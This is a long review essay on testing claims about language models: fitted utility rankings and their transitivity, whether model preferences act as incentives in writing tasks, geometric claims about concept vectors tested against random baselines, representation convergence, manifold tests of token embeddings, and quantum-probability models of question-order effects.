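Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, renaming the options, rephrasing the request and placing it among software engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But the rephrasings used near-synonyms, such as asking which option the model would "select", and a correlation is a poor test of exchange rates. If the utility gap between two countries halved and everything else on a long and varied list stayed the same, the correlation would hardly change. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore be fairly stable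 even though its exchange rates are not.

### One ordering or several

Fitting a single utility function also assumes that a model has one ranking and that its inconsistencies are noise around that ranking. If the noise is the same for every outcome, researchers can test this assumption without knowing the shape of the noise. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. It is therefore at least as large as either, so the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. Thurstone's model with equal standard deviations predicts 91%. A rate of 75% would violate the requirement, even though the model would still usually choose A over C and its preferences would contain no cycle.

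Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. Using four sets of 50 items, they asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

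Some violations would occur by chance, because a finite number of answers gives only an estimate of each probability. To account for this, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their averages. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger gap never made a win less likely. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. For every model on every set of items, the real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

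The violations varied greatly in size. The average excess over the simulations across triples was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car questions but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The second figure is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these patterns, and they say their test rules out models such as the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering*. But their test assumes equal noise, and that model gives each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. A then beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single ordering. However, unequal noise can't produce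 a cycle like the one with the athlete, because in Thurstone's model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several preference orderings and uses one of them for each answer. Each ordering can be consistent even when the combined answers form a cycle. Suppose a model ranks three options A > B > C in a third of its answers, B > C > A in another third, and C > A > B in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The philosopher Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

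A fitted model with up to five orderings, each with its own weight and some random guessing, predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest on the self-driving car and half-life questions and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

The extra orderings sometimes seem to reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and item set, the fit produced essentially one ordering, although these combinations had failed the transitivity test too. Something other than multiple orderings must explain those failures, perhaps unequal noise or noise that affects related items together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this second kind of noise from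 multiple orderings, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they inferred.

These results are compatible with the high accuracy in *Utility Engineering*. Accuracy there depends only on which outcome the model chooses more often in each pair, not on how much more often, so it can stay high while the probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity. The lists also differ. Many triples have an obvious order when the outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid impact, but far fewer do when all 50 items are people in the path of a car.

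### Preferences as incentives

Mazeika and colleagues also tested their utilities on open questions, where the model wasn't limited to answering "A" or "B". They asked, for example, which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The lead author regarded this as a test of what models do, because what language models say is effectively what they do. The critic who had reworded the questions about lives replied that no painting was at stake and that a model can easily recognise a hypothetical question. The lead author's view is reasonable for a chatbot giving advice, but it doesn't show that the utilities would affect how a model carries out a task.

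Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly. They first repeated the forced choices with seven language models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and political policies. They fitted Thurstone's model separately for each combination of language model and kind of outcome, holding out 5% of the pairs. The fitted utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and no combination fell below 88.9%.

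Part of this success probably came from a preference for larger numbers. Each outcome about religion combined a group with a number of people. In every model's ranking of these outcomes, the top three each saved 1,000 people and the bottom three each saved one. A preference for larger numbers would be enough to make many of these choices correctly, which may be why accuracy was highest for religion, at 98.6%. Accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which have no such numbers, so the models also had consistent rankings that did not depend on numbers.

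Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model writing tasks framed as competitions: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without being told the outcomes.

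If the utilities worked as incentives, the high-utility outcome should have led to better writing. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that changing the prompt could affect quality at all. The win rates exclude ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as the winner | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | High-utility | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
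| With or without an instruction to make a strong effort | With the instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model described as "world-class" or as "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility outcomes did no better than chance and had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for more effort had a reliable effect in 25 of them. The judges ranked one text above the other in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison and declared the rest ties. The interval is consistent with an average effect of a few percentage points, but not with one close to the effect of asking for more effort.

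Zhou and Ackerman also tested several explanations that would have made the null result less interesting. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger effects. Letting the models reason first did not help on the essay task, the only task where Zhou and Ackerman tried it. The models could clearly have written better, because the effort instruction improved on ordinary prompts and the high-utility outcomes did not.

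Two features of the design limit the conclusion. The prompts included instructions not to mention the sponsor and to concentrate on the task, so a model following them might have ignored the promised outcome. And in three of the four kinds of outcome, even the low-utility options were mostly good, such as one person saved instead of a thousand. The experiment with harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the writing when it is bad enough. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and did not report fitted utilities for them. If a fitted scale included such outcomes, its lower end might predict a drop in quality.

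### Evidence for a stronger claim about values

Someone who says that a language model has values may mean only that its answers to a certain kind of question follow a consistent ranking. The forced choices support this weaker claim, though the answers may follow more than one ranking. The stronger claim is that the model has goals that guide its behaviour in general. The incentive experiment is evidence against one version of this claim, that a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

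A model's preference ranking might still affect its decisions without affecting its effort, just as a surgeon's political views may affect which charities the surgeon supports but not how carefully the surgeon operates. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So Zhou and Ackerman's suggestion that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern applies better to writing essays than to allocating money or medical care.

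A convincing test of the stronger claim would have the model make decisions in a realistic task that doesn't resemble a questionnaire. Researchers could first measure the exchange rates, then have the model distribute scarce medical supplies among clinics. Suppose it must choose between saving one Japanese patient and saving five Americans. A rate of ten to one predicts that it will save the Japanese patient, while the rate of 1.7 from the reworded question predicts that it will save the Americans. If the model kept choosing the smaller group wherever the ten-to-one rate predicted it, that would be strong evidence for the stronger claim, because a rule of saving as many people as possible would predict the opposite. If it always saved the larger group, the ten-to-one rate would describe only its answers to the original questions.

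Researchers could go further by changing the fitted utilities through training and checking whether the allocation changes by the predicted amount. Mazeika and colleagues did the first half when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on held-out pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In answers to open questions, it named the highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. Both results came from questions about what the model would choose, so the experiment did not show whether training had changed how it would carry out a task.

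## Geometric claims tested against random baselines

A fitted utility function places outcomes along a line, whereas geometric theories place concepts in a space with many dimensions and treat nearby points as similar. Psychologists applied such spaces to people's judgements of similarity long before language models existed, and some tested whether those judgements could be represented as distances.

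### Whether similarity behaves like distance

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky gathered evidence against each of the three axioms that define a distance d.

| Axiom | Requirement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality | d(a, a) is zero for every a | Listeners called two identical Morse signals "same" 97% of the time for E but only 84% for B |
| Symmetry | d(a, b) = d(b, a) | 66 of 69 people preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse |
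| Triangle inequality | d(a, c) is at most d(a, b) + d(b, c) | Jamaica is like Cuba, and Cuba was like the Soviet Union, but Jamaica was not like the Soviet Union |

The Morse code figures come from an experiment that Ernst Rothkopf published in 1957. If perceived similarity depended only on distance, every signal would be equally similar to itself. Tversky tested symmetry with 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent member. For every pair, most people preferred the sentence that compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one. Similarity ratings on a 20-point scale were also higher on average when the less prominent country came first, which suggests that the asymmetry isn't only a fact about English.

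The Jamaican example is an illustration, and dissimilarity ratings alone could not have shown whether the triangle inequality fails. Suppose people rate the three pairs at 1, 1 and 5. These ratings violate the inequality, because 5 is more than 1 + 1. But ratings have no natural zero, so we can add 3 to each one, and the resulting 4, 4 and 8 satisfy it. In 1982, Tversky and Itamar Gati made the inequality testable by also assuming that dissimilarities along a single dimension add up. They then found violations, mainly for figures that differed in two easily separated features.

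Tversky proposed to replace distances with lists of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, then

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures how much a set of features matters. The first term counts what the two share, and the others subtract what only one of them has. Suppose that North Korea and China share features worth 5, that North Korea has others worth 3 and China others worth 8, and that θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 1.9, while China's similarity to North Korea is 0.4.

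Defenders of spatial models kept the distances and added terms to them. Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that two items seem less similar when they lie in a crowded part of the space. She modeled perceived dissimilarity as d(a, b) + uδ(a) + vδ(b), where d is the distance between the items, δ is the density of other items nearby, and u and v are free parameters. An item's dissimilarity to itself then depends on the density around it, and the order of comparison matters if u and v differ. Density can be calculated from the map itself, so the assumption can be tested, and experiments by James Corter in 1987 gave it little support. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 for a looser version, in which each item has its own bias, unrelated to similarity.

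These repaired models still limit which asymmetries can occur. In Krumhansl's formula, the asymmetry between a and b is (u − v)(δ(a) − δ(b)). These differences sum to zero around any three items, much as the probabilities around a triangle must balance in Song and colleagues' test of detailed balance. But Tversky's formula implies the same cancellation whenever each feature contributes a fixed amount to f. Asymmetric judgements therefore rule out a pure distance model, but they can't show whether people compare features or use distances with added biases.

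### Right angles after whitening

In a language model researchers can read off the vectors directly, but the model's behaviour does not fix the angles between them. The last step of the computation gives each possible next token y the probability

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where λ(x) is a vector for the text so far, γ(y) is a vector for the token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If we double the first coordinate of every γ and halve the first coordinate of every λ, all the products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. The angles between tokens change.

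Anyone who makes claims about angles therefore has to choose a set of coordinates. Kiho Park and colleagues chose *whitening*, which subtracts the average token vector and then rescales the space until the tokens vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Suppose the tokens have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

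In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park and colleagues derived what hierarchies should look like in this space. Moving from "animal" towards "mammal" should change which animal the model is likely to name, but not whether it names an animal. The step from the animal vector to the mammal vector should therefore be at right angles to the animal vector, and so should the step from "reptile" to "mammal". A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, should form a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from the tokens that belong to it and found the predicted shapes in Gemma-2B, a small Google model whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They checked the right angles on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

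Satvik Golechha and colleagues then ran the published code on other lists of words. One list grouped words under emotions such as joy and sadness, and another had five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. Both lists produced right angles and simplices that looked much like those for animals. The same shapes also appeared when the researchers replaced the model's trained token vectors with random ones.

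Part of the explanation is that two random directions in a space this large are usually almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions. For 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.022, so roughly 95% of random pairs lie within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Simplices arise by chance even more easily, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do.

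Simple arithmetic also explains the right angle between a category and the step to its subcategory. Suppose whitening has made three token vectors, a, b and c, perpendicular, each with length 1. An invented category contains all three tokens, and its subcategory contains only a. If the category's vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3, its dot product with a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. Its dot product with the step to the subcategory, which is a minus the average, is therefore zero. The right angle appears whatever the tokens mean, because the category includes its subcategory. Gemma's vocabulary has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make them all exactly perpendicular, but in 2,048 dimensions it gets close for most pairs.

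### Park's reply

Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several. One paired each subcategory with a random parent category. If high dimension alone produced the result, the random pairing should have made no difference. But if a parent and a child are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child is −0.71. The cosines for random parents were away from zero, while those for real parents were close to it.

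For another baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the tokens but kept the token lists unchanged. After the shuffle, a child concept might have the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, as expected from the arithmetic of averages. Park acknowledged that set inclusion is enough to produce them, but said the paper was about hierarchies of meaning.

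To test whether the right angles came from the model or from the overlap between word sets, they split the words so that the estimates for parent and child no longer shared tokens. The right angles then disappeared with shuffled vectors but remained with the model's real ones. This makes sense if the model represents the category, because a mammal left out of the estimate for "animal" is still an animal, so its real vector should extend just as far in the animal direction, while there is no reason to expect this of a shuffled vector.

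Park also disputed the emotion result. Golechha and colleagues had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but they had plotted the words for joy without estimating a vector for joy itself. When Park estimated both vectors from the same lists, the cosine between them was 0.2246, an angle of about 77 degrees. This is ten standard deviations from what random directions would give, so the vectors were not simply perpendicular. Park replied that some contexts should make both words more likely, which seems right, since both are more likely in a sentence about feelings than in one about tax.

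The reply is weaker on simplices. Park said the theory's contribution was to give each concept a vector with a definite length, from which the simplices follow, and that the tokens of each category should cluster at the corners. In practice the tokens are somewhat dispersed. A reasonable test would be to compare how tightly they cluster with how tightly the tokens of nonsense categories do, but the existence of a simplex is not a reasonable test.

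Golechha and colleagues thought the new shuffling controls were much better, but they were still concerned about steering. If joy is not the opposite of sadness in this space, we should not expect subtracting the sadness vector from a model's activations to make its text joyful. The split test does not address that concern, but it does show that the trained vectors carry information about hierarchies that an invented hierarchy would lack, which the original plots had not shown.

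### Whether different networks converge

The baselines in that dispute applied to one network at a time. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether pictures close together in one network had captions close together in the other.

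There are several ways to score the match. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the pattern of similarities among all the items and gives 1 for a perfect match. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is a local measure that finds each item's k closest neighbours in both networks and reports the fraction that the two networks share.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is width, the number of dimensions d in a representation. For two independent tables of random numbers with n rows and d columns, the simplest version of CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, noise would score about 0.5 at 1,024 dimensions and about 0.89 at eight times as many. Real representations are less evenly spread than random numbers,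 which lowers the baseline, but the baseline still rises with width. The chance score for mKNN with k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

Comparisons between deeper networks also have more chances to produce a high score by luck. Researchers usually don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks.

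Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They scrambled which caption belonged to which picture, used the same scrambled order for every layer, and again took the best score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that unrelated representations would produce. If s is the raw score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.60 with τ at 0.50, and a large pair scores 0.70 with τ at 0.65. The raw score goes up with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

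The comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models and used 1,024 images with their texts, as in the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the networks match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Video models showed a similar pattern, although only the larger ones showed the local trend.

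The surviving claim is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues call it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one, because networks that matched globally would also match locally. That inference is valid, but the Platonic hypothesis attracted attention for the stronger claim that networks converge on a single shared model of reality, and their results leave little evidence for that. The global trend "largely disappears" but not completely, since the correlation is still 0.45.

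In their defence, Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, the measure that survived calibration. Their best scores were about 0.16, meaning that networks shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. Calibration can't settle this because it only shows that the overlap is well above the 1% expected by chance.

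Shuffling all the captions is also a lenient test. If both networks merely grouped dogs with dogs and churches with churches, their neighbourhoods would overlap far more than they would with shuffled captions, and the overlap might grow as networks got better at recognising topics. A stricter baseline would swap captions only within a topic, so that one church gets another church's caption. If the overlap stayed well above this baseline, the networks would have to share something finer than topics.

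### A test for smooth surfaces

Many geometric theories of language models assume that a model's vectors lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does, and usually has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. They looked at token embeddings, the vectors that a model first looks up for each token.

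The method counts the points within a distance r of a given token. If points cover a surface evenly, this count grows as r², because area does. In a shape with D dimensions, it grows as rᴰ. The dimension is therefore the slope of the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of r. If that slope changes significantly near a token, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis there.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a more permissive hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. Such a space can resemble a sheet of cardboard, which is three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger distances. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise. It would rise for a point on a thread attached to a ball, because a large enough radius would reach the ball, which has more dimensions than the thread.

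The significance threshold was 0.001. The last column gives the number of tokens expected to fail by chance if every token met the manifold hypothesis and nobody corrected for the number of tests.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Expected by chance, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

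The last two columns are uncomfortably similar. Robinson and colleagues state that their reported p-values account for multiple testing. If so, chance does not explain the counts. Even without a correction, the smallest p-values, from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, would be surprising, because the smallest among 50,000 tests of true hypotheses would typically be around 2 × 10⁻⁵. A single real exception would show that the whole set is not a manifold of the assumed kind. But how much trouble irregular tokens cause depends partly on how many there are. Running the same procedure on points sampled from a known smooth surface would show how many false alarms it gives.

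The estimated dimension also varied greatly from token to token. For GPT-2 at small distances, a quarter of the tokens had estimates of 20 or less and a quarter had 531 or more. Such high estimates rest on very little data. In 389 dimensions, the median for GPT-2, a ball containing one token would grow to contain the entire vocabulary if its radius increased by about 3%.

The test also depends on an assumption about curvature. A wiggly enough curve can pass smoothly through any finite set of points, so without a limit on bending, every vocabulary would lie on a manifold. Similarly, in causal abstraction, every algorithm fits a network if the maps are unrestricted. Robinson and colleagues set the limit through the "reach", a distance that is small when a surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. They estimated it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A rejection therefore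 means that the surface is either not a manifold or more sharply bent than they assumed. Passing the test does not show that a token lies on a manifold.

Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to produce less stable answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry through to the output of almost any transformer (the standard design of language models). One condition is that the user collects enough output tokens without exceeding the length of the context window. When the dimensions are estimated at small distances, Mistral needs 97 tokens and meets the condition, but GPT-2 needs 1,038 and its window holds only 1,024. When the dimensions are estimated at larger distances, all four models meet it. The proof concerns the shape of the set of outputs and does not show how much any one answer would change. Experimenters could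 measure that by comparing paraphrases with and without the irregular tokens, which Robinson and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the rejection means for smooth theories

These results are a direct problem for theories that measure the distance between two meanings along a smooth surface of token embeddings. They bear less directly on theories about later layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026), for example, develops a geometric framework for a model's internal representations, and a test on the input embeddings does not establish what shape those representations take after many layers of computation.

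Other theories use the same words to mean something else. In *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, Liang (2026) describes the transformer as an equation on a "semantic fiber bundle". The manifold is the line of token positions, starting from the first token, and Liang attaches the full space of possible vectors at each position. Both the line and the full space are smooth, whatever shape the vocabulary forms inside that space. The results of Robinson and colleagues therefore don't contradict Liang's axiom, and no measurement could, because any sequence of tokens can be numbered along a line.

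Liang is open about this, calling the geometry "the map, not the territory". The evidence for the framework has to come from what it predicts, and Liang reports six groups of experiments. Some of the most exact results could hardly have come out differently. One concerns a normalisation step that rescales each vector x to

√d · x / √(|x|² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The theory predicts that the network's greatest sensitivity near x = 0 is proportional to ε^(−1/2). In 4,500 measurements on three models, the exponent was −0.5000 and the fit was perfect to six digits. But when x is close to zero, the formula simply multiplies it by √(d/ε). Liang concedes that the exponent is "algebraically guaranteed", yet still describes its recovery as a "profoundly non-trivial validation". It confirms that the software computes the formula correctly. The measurements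 also used vectors with a length of 10⁻¹⁰, which isolates the effect of ε but is far from normal operation.

Another experiment does use a random baseline. Each layer of a transformer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Swapping the two changes the result, and Liang compared the direction of that change with a direction calculated from the theory. The median cosine was 0.79 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.84 for GPT-2, against about 0.03 for random directions. Random directions are too weak a baseline here, because ordinary calculus guarantees the agreement for any two smooth operations if the steps are small enough. The networks take full-sized steps, where agreement is not guaranteed, and in the last layers tested the average cosine fell to 0.11 and −0.19. Liang attributes this to higher-order terms, so both high and low agreement are treated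 as consistent with the theory. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a better baseline.

A riskier prediction of the framework is an upper limit on how many tokens a model can handle before its attention breaks down. Liang derived the limit for random text and tested it on random tokens. With the full dimension of the attention vectors, the limit was between 10¹⁴ and 10⁷¹ tokens. With a smaller "effective dimension" calculated from the weights, it was 115 tokens for Qwen3-0.6B and 1 for both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B. In all three models, prediction error jumped between input lengths of 32 and 48 tokens.

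Liang calls this order-of-magnitude agreement. For two of the three models, however, the upper limit of one token is wrong, because they handled about 32. The formula also gives Qwen a limit over a hundred times as high as the others', although all three broke down at the same length. LLaMA handles 128,000 tokens of ordinary text and Gemma 8,192, which Liang attributes to ordinary text being much less random. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the mismatch on random tokens, which the limit was meant for.

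Liang argues that asymmetry between the input and output weights of a feed-forward network keeps its vectors from growing out of control. The most informative experiment altered the networks by forcing these weights to mirror each other. This made the vectors grow between 78 and 1,541 times as much as usual in four of five models, but had almost no effect in the fifth, Gemma-3-1B. In Qwen3-0.6B, the vector length at the last layer rose from 815 to about 9.9 million.

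Liang then replaced the mirrored output weights with random ones. Random antisymmetric weights, which should stabilise the network according to the theory, reduced the length to 7,680. Random symmetric weights of the same overall strength, which should not have this effect, reduced it to 23,269. The length was therefore about three times smaller with antisymmetric weights, a difference in the predicted direction. But the symmetric weights still cut the length by a factor of 425, so most of the reduction did not require antisymmetric weights. Liang also trained networks with a similar mirroring constraint from the start, and they remained stable, with slightly worse predictions. Liang therefore limits the claim to networks altered after training.

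## Quantum probability tested on people and language models

Some of Liang's experiments could hardly have failed. By contrast, quantum cognition, which describes human judgement with the probability rules of quantum physics, has produced at least one prediction about opinion polls that ordinary data could easily have contradicted. The prediction has no free parameters. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) derived it in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, using only the mathematics of quantum theory and without claiming that quantum processes occur in the brain.

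### Clinton, Gore and the order of questions

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first. When each question was asked first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When each was asked second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

In classical probability, "yes to Clinton and yes to Gore" is the same event whichever question comes first. A classical model can produce order effects with an added rule for how the first question influences the second answer, but the laws of probability don't restrict that rule. Wang and Busemeyer looked for a restriction in the pairs of answers from the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions.

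| Clinton | Gore | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes | No | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No | Yes | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No | No | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The first and last rows change by more than seven points. But the two middle rows, where the answers differ, change in opposite directions by nearly the same amount, so their sum is 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts that the two sums are equal, a prediction they call the QQ (quantum question) equality.

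### Why projections give equal disagreement

In the model, an arrow of length 1 represents a person's state of belief. In the simplest version, each answer is a direction, with yes and no to the same question at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, on that direction. After the person answers, the shadow on that answer's direction, stretched back to length 1, becomes the new arrow, so the second question starts from a different state.

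Wang and Busemeyer give an example in which the yes directions for Clinton and Gore are 45 degrees apart. The arrow starts close to both, so the probability of a yes to the first question is 0.70 if it is about Clinton and 0.96 if it is about Gore. Whatever the first answer is, the arrow then lies 45 degrees from both answers to the other question, so yes and no each have a probability of 0.5. The gap between the two politicians therefore disappears when the question about them is asked second, and the two answers differ half the time in either order.

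In larger spaces an answer can be a plane or something bigger, but the result still holds. Let P be the projection onto yes for Clinton and Q the projection onto yes for Gore, so that 1 − P and 1 − Q are the projections onto no. With Clinton first, the probability of two different answers is the expected value, in the person's initial state, of

P(1 − Q)P + (1 − P)Q(1 − P) = P + Q − PQ − QP.

The simplification uses only the fact that applying a projection twice is the same as applying it once. Exchanging P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so asking about Gore first gives the same probability. This holds for every initial state and every pair of projections, so there is nothing to adjust. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) states the equality in an equivalent form, in which people give the same answer to both questions equally often whichever question comes first.

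The simplest version, with one direction per answer, makes the stronger prediction that the chance of switching to a different answer is the same after every first answer. The Gallup poll contradicts this. The chance was 8% after yes to Clinton, 38% after no to Clinton, 26% after yes to Gore and 11% after no to Gore. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) sets out requirements of this kind, called the GR equations, and most existing data sets fail them. Quantum models of these polls therefore need larger spaces, which can fit many more patterns of answers but must still obey the QQ equality.

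### Seventy-two data sets and one exception

A single poll with samples of this size is a weak test because it could easily miss a true five-point difference in disagreement between the two orders. The other early tests had the same problem. In a laboratory experiment with 224 people, even a 7.6-point difference was not statistically significant.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, therefore collected 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and added two laboratory experiments. The equality held closely across the 72 data sets. This is impressive support because the order effects varied in size and direction, and nobody had adjusted the prediction to fit them.

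A 1999 Gallup poll was an exception. It asked whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Of the people asked about Rose first, 34% gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19% of those asked about Jackson first, a gap far too large to be chance. Wang and Busemeyer wrote that their model predicts this failure of the equality. The equality assumes that only the first answer changes a person's state before the second question, but in this poll the interviewers described each player's offence just before asking about him.

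*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could count each description as part of the question. That would leave two longer questions with nothing between them, so the equality should hold again. Wang and Busemeyer can answer that hearing a description moves the arrow without projecting it, so a question with a description attached is no longer a single projection. That is mathematically correct, but plenty of survey questions contain information, and someone needs to state in advance which of them are exempt. The Rose and Jackson results had been in print since 2002, so "predicts" is too strong a word for this case. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a later statement of the case for quantum models, stresses that they have no free parameter that could absorb a failure. The equality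 has no such parameter, but in this case an assumption absorbed the failure instead.

The same models should also obey the equality when researchers use them to explain other judgements. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) used the equality as one of three tests of quantum explanations for why people sometimes judge "A and B" more likely than A alone, and concluded that the models cannot explain this error.

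### A classical rule that also passes

Wang and Busemeyer argued that Bayesian models and Markov models (in which the next state depends only on the present one) do not generally satisfy the equality. Their claim allows for exceptions, and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a simple classical model that does satisfy it. In this model, people answer the first question normally. With some fixed probability they then repeat that answer to the second question, and otherwise they answer the second as if they had not been asked the first.

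Suppose 50% of people would say yes to Clinton and 68% to Gore when asked about him first, and 40% of the time people repeat their first answer on the second question. Gore's rating in second position is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68, or about 61%, and Clinton's is 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or about 57%. Gallup found 60% and 57%. People who don't repeat their first answer answer the two questions independently, and only they can give two different answers. The share who do is therefore the same in both orders, 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68), or 30%.

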